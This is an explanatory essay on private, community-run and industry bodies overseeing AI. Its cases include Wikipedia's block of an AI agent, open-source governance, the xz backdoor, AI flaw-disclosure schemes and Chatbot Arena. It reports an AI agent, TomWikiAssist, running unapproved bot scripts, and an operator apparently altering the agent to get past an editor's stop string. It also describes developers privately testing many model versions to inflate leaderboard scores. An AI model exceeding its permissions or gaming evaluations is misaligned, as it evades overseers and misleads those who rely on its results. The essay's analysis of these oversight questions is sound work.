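# Community-run and private bodies as overseers of AI systems

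## What are private and community-run overseers, and what could they do?

A private overseer of AI is any body outside government that sets rules for AI systems, checks them, or penalises breaches. Examples include the volunteers who edit Wikipedia, the engineers on a standards committee, an industry association that can expel a member, a testing firm with a government licence, and a review board that a company sets up to hear complaints about itself. Some proponents want such bodies to supplement government regulation of AI, while others want them to take over much of it.

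Much of the discussion uses the term "private governance", but writers mean quite different things by it. The policy analyst Dean Ball uses it very broadly in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. For Ball, governing means setting rules for how people use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding rule-breakers to account. Private governance is all the governing that happens outside formal governments, including by families and by insurers, even though the state regulates insurers heavily. "Self-regulation" is much narrower. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, adopt a definition in which an industry-level organisation, such as a trade association, sets and enforces rules for the firms in its industry. Supporters and critics can easily talk past one another, because Ball defends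 the broad kind and says outright that he does not mean governance by industry, while a critic such as Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, criticises the narrow kind.

Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US government tests their models under voluntary agreements with the developers, through a Commerce Department unit called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but many writers still use the old name.

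In the United States these companies largely police themselves. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). California has had a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, since 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect that how the state applies it will matter well beyond California. In Congress, three bills would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them would leave the testing to private organisations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

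### Four tasks

Oversight is several jobs, and a body that does one of them well may have no means of doing another.

Private bodies can write standards for others to follow. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a private group, publishes technical standards for embedding in an image or video a record of where it came from, so that platforms can recognise and label AI-generated material. Publishing a standard does not ensure that companies follow it. The Oversight Board, a committee that Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, noted with concern in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* that Meta reportedly applies the C2PA standards inconsistently, even to output from its own AI tools.

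Someone also has to check the systems. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026; NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the assessment. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the testers did not need Z.ai's cooperation. To test a closed model, an outsider needs either the developer's consent or a law requiring access. CAISI has relied on consent, most recently in its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Private testers may soon have more of this work, since a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

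An overseer can also decide disputes about what the rules require in a particular case. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, Meta left it up without a label, and one of the six appealed. The Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have attached its "High Risk AI" label. The ruling binds Meta only on that post, and the Board's seven accompanying recommendations are advisory. By the time of the ruling, the Board's questions had already led Meta to investigate the accounts behind the page and remove the page.

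The last task is penalising breaches. In early March 2026 the volunteers who review new Wikipedia articles spotted machine-written text from an account called TomWikiAssist. The account turned out to belong to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. According to Gizmodo, editors blocked it indefinitely after finding that it was running unapproved bot scripts. A block is a real penalty, because the editors control who may edit the site, but it did little to the person running the agent. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that one editor had found a string of text that made the agent stop, that the string failed on the second try, and that an editor who searched the agent's public code history found signs that the operator had changed the software in between.

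### Five kinds of body

In a community-run body, the people who decide are volunteers or contributors who have earned their standing by taking part, such as Wikipedia's editors or the maintainers of open-source software. A standards body is an organisation whose committees write technical or management rules that others may adopt. A self-regulator is a body that an industry runs or funds to write rules for its members and discipline them. Some self-regulators have a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Others have no such supervisor, like the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

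A licensed verifier is a private organisation that a government authorises to check whether AI developers meet outcomes the government has set. US bills call it an "independent verification organization", or IVO, and California's SB 813 was an early attempt to create such a scheme. A company-appointed committee is a body that a company sets up and pays for to review some of the company's decisions.

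| Kind of body | Who decides | Who pays | Where its authority comes from | Tasks it can perform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-run body | Volunteers and contributors with standing | Donors and sponsors; members give their time | Consent of participants; control of its own site or code | All four, but only over what it hosts |
| Standards body | Committees of experts, many of them company employees | Members, and often buyers of the standards | Consent of adopters; buyers or laws that demand the standard | Writing rules |
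| Self-regulator | A board and staff that answer to members, a government supervisor, or both | Member firms | Membership contract; sometimes delegated power | All four, over members |
| Licensed verifier | Its own staff, within the terms of the licence | In most proposals, the developers it checks | Government licence | Checking; it also designs the tests and can refuse to certify |
| Company-appointed committee | Members whom the company or its appointees choose | The company | The company's charter for the committee | Deciding disputes; advising on rules |

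Actual bodies do not always fit one row of the table. Wong notes that commentators have compared the Oversight Board to a court, an administrative agency and a human rights tribunal, and that this uncertainty makes it hard to say by what standard to judge its work. The two kinds of body that can perform all four tasks can do so only for people who have joined or who want to use what the body controls.

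### Where the authority comes from

Why would a large company do what a private body tells it to do?

A private or community-run body may have authority over a company because the company agreed to it, through consent or a contract. Firms that join an association accept its rules, just as people who edit Wikipedia accept the site's. Such rules can be strict, and the penalties can be serious. But a firm can leave or never join, and firms that expect to fail the checks have the strongest reason to stay out.

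Gatekeepers, such as insurers, large customers and online platforms, can make a private rule binding in practice by refusing to deal with firms that don't comply, even if those firms never agreed to the rule. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman suggest that insurers could charge less to AI developers who pass an outside check, and that companies and government agencies could decline to buy from those who have not. The law would not require the check, but skipping it would be expensive. This pressure still depends partly on the state because, as they point out, insurers cannot price AI risk until liability law settles who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

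The strongest authority comes from delegation, in which a government transfers to another body the power to make, apply or enforce rules. The transfer can be small, as when a licensed verifier does the checking but the government still decides which outcomes are acceptable and can revoke the licence. According to Hadfield and Freedman, this power to grant and withdraw licences separates accredited oversight from self-regulation. Trump's request that the companies police themselves was encouragement rather than delegation, because it transferred no public power.

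A private body's rule can become law without any change to its text. The National Fire Protection Association, a private organization, writes fire codes. Until a state adopts them, they bind only those who have chosen or contracted to follow them. Once state fire marshals adopt a code into law, builders have to follow it.

Any of these overseers can be captured, meaning that it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Money is a familiar cause, and dependence on the firms for information is another. Public bodies can be captured too. Wong warns that lawmakers without technical skills can come to depend on industry and leave the decisions to it. CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office, and critics fear, according to ABC News, that the center's findings will be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Whether an overseer is public or private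 therefore does not establish whether it is independent.

### The case for private oversight

The argument in favour comes in several versions, most of which rest on three premises:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can pass and amend laws about it.
2. Most of the expertise needed to judge AI systems, and most of the access to them, lies outside government.
3. Private bodies can revise their rules quickly.

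The conclusion is that private bodies should write and apply at least some of the rules. Each premise is a factual claim, so evidence can support or weaken it.

Scholars call the gap between technology and regulation the pacing problem. According to Hadfield and Freedman, AI development cycles last weeks and months, while institutional cycles last years. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills in Congress, yet most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, which suggests that some of the delay is a drafting choice that legislators could change.

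The evidence that the American government lacks expertise is strong for now. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. According to ABC News, it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. But a bigger budget could change that, and access depends on law as much as skill. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Supporters of private oversight also do not always acknowledge that the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. The argument from expertise therefore gives most support to self-regulators and company committees, and much less to a volunteer community or an independent verifier, who would have to acquire the knowledge and the access just as a government would.

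Wikipedia is a good example of quick revision. When volunteers flagged the TomWikiAssist account on 6 March 2026, the site's guideline forbade only the use of AI to write new articles from scratch. Editors replaced it before the end of the month with a stricter one, which Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. But only a few dozen people voted, and they were setting rules for their own website. Rival companies with money at stake may take far longer. The Oversight Board took about nine months to rule on the Haifa video after the post appeared.

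Ball argues that private bodies should be quicker than governments because they have less power, not because governments are incompetent. The state can seize property and imprison people, so citizens rightly want its rules to be stable and predictable, which makes it slower to act. A private body has no such powers, so it can experiment more freely. Ball adds that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety or reliability of AI systems, or even how to state the goals of regulation precisely. He sees private governance as a way of finding out, after which government might write the best practices into law or supervise the bodies that developed them.

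This adds a premise that the short version leaves out, that experiments will improve the rules before the mistakes become too harmful. One reader of Ball's essay objected that Ball treats all regulation alike when some of the proposed rules exist to prevent deaths. Trial and error looks reasonable for labelling images, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first error might do severe harm before anyone can improve the rules.

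### The case against

The opposing argument has the same form:

1. Private bodies lack the power to compel a firm that refuses to cooperate.
2. They lack independence from the firms they oversee.
3. They lack a public mandate to settle the questions of value that AI oversight raises.

If these are true, private bodies cannot oversee AI adequately on their own.

Even people who favour private governance largely accept the claim about compulsion. Hemphill and Longstreet, who want government to let industries define their own best practices, concede that "soft law" (codes, guidelines and other instruments that create expectations no one can directly enforce) has no effective enforcement mechanism and must work through incentives. The claim holds best for bodies that rely only on consent. A body can gain some power to compel from a gatekeeper and a great deal from delegation, so whether the claim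 holds depends on how the particular body is set up.

On independence, Wong observes that Meta funds the board that judges Meta, and that self-regulation tends to be led by the largest companies, which have the most money for research and lobbying. Hadfield and Freedman argue that the conflict of interest is complete when AI companies govern themselves, because the regulator and the regulated are the same party. This is a strong objection to self-regulators and company committees. It does not obviously apply to a community funded by donations, and how far it applies to a verifier depends on who chooses and pays the verifier.

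Hadfield and Freedman distinguish a technical gap from a democratic one. The technical gap is government's lack of the knowledge needed to turn a demand like "make AI safe" into workable requirements. The democratic gap opens when companies choose on everyone's behalf what risks to accept. Private bodies can close the technical gap, they argue, but expertise gives no one a mandate to decide how much danger the public should bear in exchange for innovation. They cite a Quinnipiac poll of more than 1,500 US adults in which nearly 70 per cent said that government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That result shows demand for government action, but it is not evidence that private oversight fails.

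Hadfield and Freedman's main evidence that private governance "falls short on its own" is historical. FINRA works under a federal agency, the organisation that manages internet names did so under delegation from the US government, and state law makes fire codes binding. But they chose these few cases themselves, and another of their examples suggests the opposite. They describe railways agreeing on time zones and track gauges through a private convention, and name no public authority behind it. This is plausibly because every railway gains from keeping the same time as its neighbours, so nobody needs to force it to. A developer that skips an expensive safety test, however, may gain an advantage over those that run it. If that is right, the railway precedent applies to matters like file formats and incident-reporting forms, but not to the decision to hold back a profitable model.

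Critics also worry about the political effects of private oversight. Hadfield and Freedman think that voluntary schemes can weaken support for binding law by giving an appearance of accountability. Wong, by contrast, fears that legislators will copy industry's rules into law, along with the corporate priorities that shaped them. Either could happen, but none of these writers measures how often.

All six premises could be true together, since one argument concludes that private bodies should do part of the work and the other that they cannot do all of it. Ball calls private governance a risk and wants government to oversee the private institutions. His ties to one of his critics help explain this agreement. In the same post, he announced that he was joining Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman co-founded and runs, which now promotes licensed verifiers. They disagree mostly about the order of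 events. Ball would let private bodies experiment first and have government settle its role as the results come in, whereas Hadfield and Freedman hold that the market needs a public framework before private oversight can have any consequences.

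## How do open-source communities govern themselves, and would their methods work for AI?

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read the code, change it and pass it on. Volunteers write much of it, often alongside programmers whose employers pay them to contribute. A few of the communities that produce it have governed themselves for decades without an owner or regulator. A community that wanted to oversee AI would probably borrow some of their methods.

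### From a proposal to a release

A change usually begins with a public proposal. In the programming language Python, a contributor who wants a major change writes a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), which explains the change and argues for it. Others criticise the proposal in public and the author revises it. For a small fix, the contributor just submits the altered code and someone else reviews it.

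Each project has an official copy of its code, which only people with "commit rights" can change. A newcomer has to persuade one of these people, usually a maintainer, to accept each change, and after enough good work may earn the same rights. Python's *PEP 13* (2018), which serves as the language's constitution, requires a two-thirds vote of the core team to admit a new member. Answering users' questions and running the servers count towards membership, as does writing code. Members who contribute nothing substantial for two years can lose their vote.

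Small groups can settle everything else by talking. Boehm's *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer driven open source communities* describes how they need more formal coordination as they grow. Many large projects have a leader or council to settle disputes that the maintainers cannot resolve. Many also rely on a foundation, a non-profit body that holds the project's money and trademarks, because a loose group of volunteers often has no legal power to own anything. Debian, a free operating system that had more than a thousand contributors in the 2000s, has separate organisations hold its assets in trust, and they have no say in its decisions.

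Anyone who dislikes how an open-source project is run can copy the code and start a separate version, which programmers call forking. In December 2014, several leading contributors to Node.js, a tool for running web software, forked it because they were unhappy with how the company Joyent ran the project. They had to use a new name, io.js, because Joyent owned the Node.js trademark. The two versions merged in 2015 under a new foundation. A fork fails unless users and other contributors follow it, so much of forking's influence comes from the threat of it.

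### Three constitutions

The constitution that Debian (1998) adopted, as amended by its members in 2022, gives its developers final authority as a group. Any developer can propose a "general resolution", which needs either five sponsors or Q sponsors, whichever is fewer, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers. The quorum for the vote is 3Q. With 1,000 developers, Q is about 16, so a resolution needs five sponsors and about 47 voters. Twice the usual number of sponsors can immediately put a leader's decision on hold, and the developers then vote quickly on whether the decision stands until the full vote. A simple majority can overrule the leader, but changing the constitution requires a three-to-one majority.

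Debian's elected leader serves for one year and has little power to give orders. The leader appoints delegates who can admit or expel developers, but cannot do either directly or reverse a delegate's decision. A technical committee of up to eight developers settles disputes that discussion has failed to resolve. It may choose between other people's solutions but not design its own. Debian has held contested votes on which program should start the system, on firmware that is not free software, and on whether votes should be secret.

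The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts a large family of open-source projects, gives a single person much more power to block changes. One qualified voter can veto a change to the code, and nobody can overrule the veto. The veto counts only if the voter gives a technical reason, such as a security weakness. The foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* says this does not cause gridlock, though it may appear to. Many decisions never reach a vote, because Apache projects also use "lazy consensus", in which someone announces a plan and silence counts as agreement. When a vote is necessary, the foundation's *Decision Making* recommends leaving it open for at least 72 hours.

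The veto applies to code changes but not to releases, which need only a majority and at least three votes in favour. If it were copied unchanged for AI, it would not cover the release of a model, which is often what critics most want to stop.

| | Debian | Python | Apache projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say | All developers, by general resolution | An elected council of five | The project's management committee |
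| What one member can block | Nothing outside their own work | Nothing | Any code change, with a technical reason |
| Removing those in charge | A majority of developers can recall the leader | Two-thirds of core team voters can dismiss the council | The foundation's board can replace a committee's chair |
| Limit on any one employer | No fixed limit | Two of the five council seats | No fixed limit; people take part as individuals |

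### How power changed hands in Python

Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had the final say on the language for almost three decades, under the half-joking title "Benevolent Dictator for Life". He stepped down in July 2018, worn out by an angry dispute over a proposal he had accepted. He named no successor, and Python had no procedure for replacing him.

Python's core developers studied how other projects governed themselves, agreed on a voting method and wrote competing proposals. *PEP 8013* (Dower, 2018) proposed a "Council of Auditors" that would have the final say and could not include core developers. *PEP 8016* (Smith and Stufft, 2018) proposed an elected steering council with broad authority that it would use as rarely as possible. The steering council won in December. Core developer Brett Cannon, quoted in Changelog's *An update on Python's governance*, said it would have won under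 any method of counting. Nominations for the first council opened on 7 January 2019 and voting began two weeks later. Van Rossum won one of the five seats, which made the handover more gradual.

On paper, the council inherited nearly all power over Python. Cannon, in PyCoder's Weekly's *An update on Python's governance*, describes that power as absolute except over the council's own election and the choice of electorate. But the core team can dismiss the council by a two-thirds vote, and the council needs at least four of its five votes to expel a core team member. No more than two council members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-placed of them loses the seat to the sixth-placed candidate. If a job change breaks the rule mid-term, a council member has to resign. Python's stated reason for the limit is that even the appearance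 of one company dominating the language could erode trust.

The transition went smoothly partly because everyone already knew who the core developers were, and therefore who could vote. A new community for overseeing AI would start without an agreed list of voters. Someone would have to decide whether employees of OpenAI could vote, and whether people who had never trained a model could. Whoever made those choices would largely determine what the community went on to decide.

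The plan for outside auditors lost the Python developers' vote. They were choosing among several plans, so the result doesn't show that they objected to outsiders in general. Still, an outside body with the final say is roughly what many people want for AI, and the developers preferred to elect some of their own.

### What happened in Debian

Written rules are a poor guide to how a community behaves. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), O'Mahony and Ferraro studied Debian's first 13 years using 48 interviews, 34 election platforms and 17,317 mailing-list messages. They chose Debian because it had lasted and had changed leaders often, so their study can explain how one community succeeded but not how often communities fail.

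Debian's founder passed the leadership to a trusted lieutenant without consulting the members. The new leader called himself "president" and began several organisational projects, and members balked. He proposed an elected board to share authority, but they lost faith in him and persuaded him to withdraw from the first election. His successor led the drafting of the constitution. Its limits on the leader therefore came from the members' bad experience with one leader rather than from a theory of good government.

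Members then voted for more leadership than they had said they wanted. Candidates who promised a hands-off approach never won. Between 1999 and 2006, the average share of a candidate's platform devoted to organisational matters rose from 37 to 73 per cent. In 2006 some developers tried to recall the leader through the formal procedure. They lost and the project carried on, which O'Mahony and Ferraro treat as a sign that members had accepted the system. But turnout fell from 51–60 per cent in early elections to 43 per cent later.

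The statistical part of the study used data on 815 developers to examine who joined the leadership team in 2003. Leaders maintained about as many software packages as other developers, but theirs had far more users. Leaders had also met an average of 43 fellow developers in person, compared with fewer than ten for developers generally. Debian has records of these meetings because its developers check one another's identity documents face to face and then sign a digital key. Each additional meeting was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of being a leader, after controlling for other factors.

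I would not rely heavily on that figure, because only about eight of the 815 were leaders and the model had seven predictors. Some leadership posts also had no fixed term, so some people may have met many colleagues because they already held the job. But the general finding is believable, and the study cites similar evidence from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write internet standards. Open communities reward being known as well as doing the work. In an AI community, the people with the time and travel budget to become known would often be employees of AI companies.

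### Why the rules can last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a similar kind of self-government in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She described communities that had managed a shared pasture, fishery or irrigation system for generations, although many economists expected users to ruin such resources unless the state or a private owner took charge. She identified eight principles that the lasting communities tended to share. These communities make clear who belongs and fit their rules to local conditions. The people bound by the rules can help change them, and the monitors answer to those people. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, members have an easy way to settle disputes, and the government lets the group organise itself. Larger systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

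Debian fits most of this quite well. It has a defined membership, rules that members can rewrite, public discussion that makes misconduct easy to spot, and a committee for disputes. Members who helped make a rule have more reason to accept it when it goes against them.

The comparison has two weak points, though. First, fish can run out, but a million people can copy a program without using it up. Open-source communities can instead exhaust the time and patience of their maintainers. Second, Ostrom studied only resources whose users could badly hurt one another but could not do major harm to outsiders. Advanced AI does not meet that condition. If a group of developers agreed on lax rules for a dangerous model, most of the people at risk would be outside the group, and the eight principles would not give them a vote.

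### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on them. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, which in hindsight look like part of the same operation, complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to hand over some control. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby project. Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers.

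Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor about five weeks after its release, while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He reported it publicly on 29 March 2024. The backdoored version had reached test editions of Debian and other systems but not their main stable releases.

Tan had earned trust the way open-source communities ask people to earn it, through more than two years of helpful work. A track record is good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of intent, because a patient attacker can do honest work for a while. The shortage of volunteers made this worse, since an exhausted maintainer has little time or energy to investigate the one person offering help.

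XZ Utils had nothing like Debian's identity checks, which would have made it harder to keep up a false name. But Debian still distributed the backdoored version of XZ Utils in its test edition, because it takes most of its software from other projects and had not vetted their maintainers. An AI overseer that carefully screened its own staff could have the same problem with a testing tool or dataset from outside.

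Supporters of open source can fairly say that Freund was able to trace the fault because the software was open to inspection. But he went looking because of a half-second delay, and the package that users installed differed from the public code that reviewers could read. The case shows that public code and a good reputation are not enough when a small project protects something valuable and a capable attacker is willing to wait. It does not show that communities are more vulnerable than companies, which can also hire a spy.

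### The Agentic AI Foundation

Open-source governance already covers some of the software used with AI models. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Block, a payments company, contributed an agent framework called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) hosted ten projects, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

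Seats on the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation go mostly to the members that pay the highest fees. According to its fee schedule, top-tier membership costs $350,000 to $370,000, is limited to eight members and guarantees each a seat on the board. The eight are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members in the next tier elect a shared representative. Universities, non-profits and government bodies can join free as associates, without a vote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, is an associate, according to the membership announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which put the total membership at 305 organisations. The institute tests frontier models for the US government, but it has less formal power in the foundation than several of the companies whose models it tests.

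Companies also dominate the technical side. Nalley (2026), who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the committee reviewing new projects has one member from each top-tier company, though anyone may watch its meetings. Seven working groups draft proposals on subjects such as security and identity. As of May 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* listed company employees in all fourteen chair and co-chair positions, including those of the group on governance, risk and regulation.

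The board controls the budget, membership and admission of new projects, but each project keeps full control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Since July 2025, MCP has accepted public proposals under a process inspired by Python and another programming language, Rust (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its lead maintainers can still veto any decision. MCP's governance page compares their role to that of a Benevolent Dictator for Life, the arrangement Python abandoned in 2018. A second lead maintainer joined in April 2026, and an Amazon engineer joined the wider group of core maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Moving MCP to a neutral foundation changed who holds the project more than who decides what goes into it.

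None of these powers lets the foundation test a member's model, delay its release or punish the company for a bad release. The foundation's work can still affect safety. Nalley describes how attackers can exploit MCP to trick users into granting access they shouldn't, and says the maintainers are working on better ways to establish which programs to trust. A fix to the protocol can spread to every product that adopts it.

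Competitors readily agree on this sort of rule. In January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released a joint extension to MCP that lets tools display interactive screens inside a chat, and both companies benefit if it works everywhere. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the companies involved "want to make a market here". That gives them a good reason to share a protocol, as the railways had to share a track gauge, but not to let a committee hold back a profitable model.

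### What would carry over to AI

The rules about who decides are the easiest to borrow because they don't depend on the thing under review being software. An AI oversight board could copy Python's limit on members from any one employer, or tighten it so that employees of AI developers are always a minority overall. It could let a set number of reviewers pause an approval until a vote, as Debian does, and require a technical reason for every veto, as Apache does. Publishing the reasons would let outsiders see when a board was deferring to a company.

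Enforcement is much harder to copy. An Apache veto works because the project controls its own code, so a change that reviewers refuse stays out. With a closed model, the developer holds the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and runs the servers. A community could vote unanimously against a release and the developer could go ahead anyway. The vote would have force only if a law, a contract or a gatekeeper backed it. Review is also different. A skilled programmer can often find a fault by reading code, but reading a model's weights reveals far less about how it will behave, so reviewers need to run tests. For a closed model, they need the developer's permission to do so.

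A lot of AI isn't closed: protocols, testing tools and open-weight models are all public. I think a community can govern its own versions of the protocols and tools just as Debian governs an operating system. The argument is less convincing for powerful open-weight models, because of the right to fork.

The right to copy a project and continue it independently protects users of ordinary software from bad maintainers, but it can also let an AI developer avoid good oversight. If a community insists on a safeguard in an open-weight model, anyone who objects can copy the model, try to remove the safeguard and carry on with their own version.

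Damage from a released AI model is also harder to undo. After Freund's report, Linux distributors withdrew the bad version of xz and users installed a clean one, which worked because nearly all of them wanted the backdoor gone. If a community discovers that a released model gives real help with making a biological weapon, it can publish a safer version. Most users may switch, but the few who want the weapon will keep the old one. Review for dangers of this kind has to come before release, while the developer still holds the only copy.

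## What oversight of AI do outside communities already carry out?

People with no legal authority over AI companies test released models, vote on which give better answers and record the harm the models cause. Many of their methods come from software security, where outsiders have long reported faults to the companies responsible.

### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw first reports it privately to the company that makes the software, so that attackers can't use it. The company then has time to fix the flaw, typically 90 days according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, before the researcher publishes it. The deadline keeps the company from putting off the fix. In 2015 Google published a flaw before Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment. Google had no authority over Microsoft,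 but by publishing the flaw it could embarrass the company for the delay.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that companies know they are all talking about the same flaw. Security tools around the world rely on these numbers. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme under contract to the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

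In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire with no renewal. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute, but by then some of the programme's board members had announced a CVE Foundation that could take over the programme. Their press release, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), cited long-standing worries about a global resource "being tied to a single government sponsor." The European Union's cybersecurity agency developed its own system for identifying vulnerabilities.

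The CVE programme's funding now looks safer, having moved from what was left over in CISA's budget to a protected line, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, no longer sees much need to replace the existing arrangement. But MITRE has refused to show the new contract even to the programme's board. The board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the decisions. Researchers who report flaws therefore depend on a register they neither fund nor control. A register of AI flaws would also need funding, and would be safer if it came from several funders.

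### Reporting flaws in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors, proposed extending these customs to AI. At the time, people who found a flaw either emailed one developer, and perhaps never heard back, or posted it on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the paper's three recommendations. Researchers would file reports in a standard format and follow rules of good conduct, such as protecting users' privacy. Developers would offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every developer affected and track what each one did, because a flaw in one model often exists in others with similar training data or designs.

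Many AI companies were not ready for outsiders to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws specifically. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, accepted reports of them, as did only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations.

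Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason is fair for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not for one that extracts instructions for a weapon. The second makes the practice hard to copy from software, because the 90-day deadline assumes that the company can produce a fix. If it can't, publication gives attackers a working method without protecting users. Piao and colleagues also found that most publicly reported AI incidents involved unsafe content, while companies' policies concentrated on technical security. But an exclusion doesn't prove that a company ignores the problem, since some companies take such reports through a separate channel.

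Parts of the 2025 proposal now exist. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors. The team built a single form with six required questions, consulting companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the design. The form produces a machine-readable report and can send it to the developers, security agencies and databases the reporter selects. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

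Legal protection for researchers has improved too. The US Justice Department had already said that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs paying outsiders to report flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which protects researchers only where the developer has adopted it. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor in 67 per cent of the company policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that did not.

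### A public vote and the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one. The site opened in 2023, and its rankings soon became very influential in the press and the industry.

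Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Arena using records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

This inflates scores even if nobody cheats on any single test, because a score based on a limited number of votes partly reflects luck. If a developer tests *N* equally good versions, the highest score will on average be higher than the score of any one version, and the gap grows with *N*. To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

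Arena replied in *Our Response* that the gap between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. That is true, since each score could easily have been 20 points higher or lower. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that margin.

The size of the benefit is harder to determine. The study's simulation doesn't settle it, because one part of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in.

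Arena is probably right that new votes remove the luck, but a company can still gain an advantage by picking or training a version that suits Arena's voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

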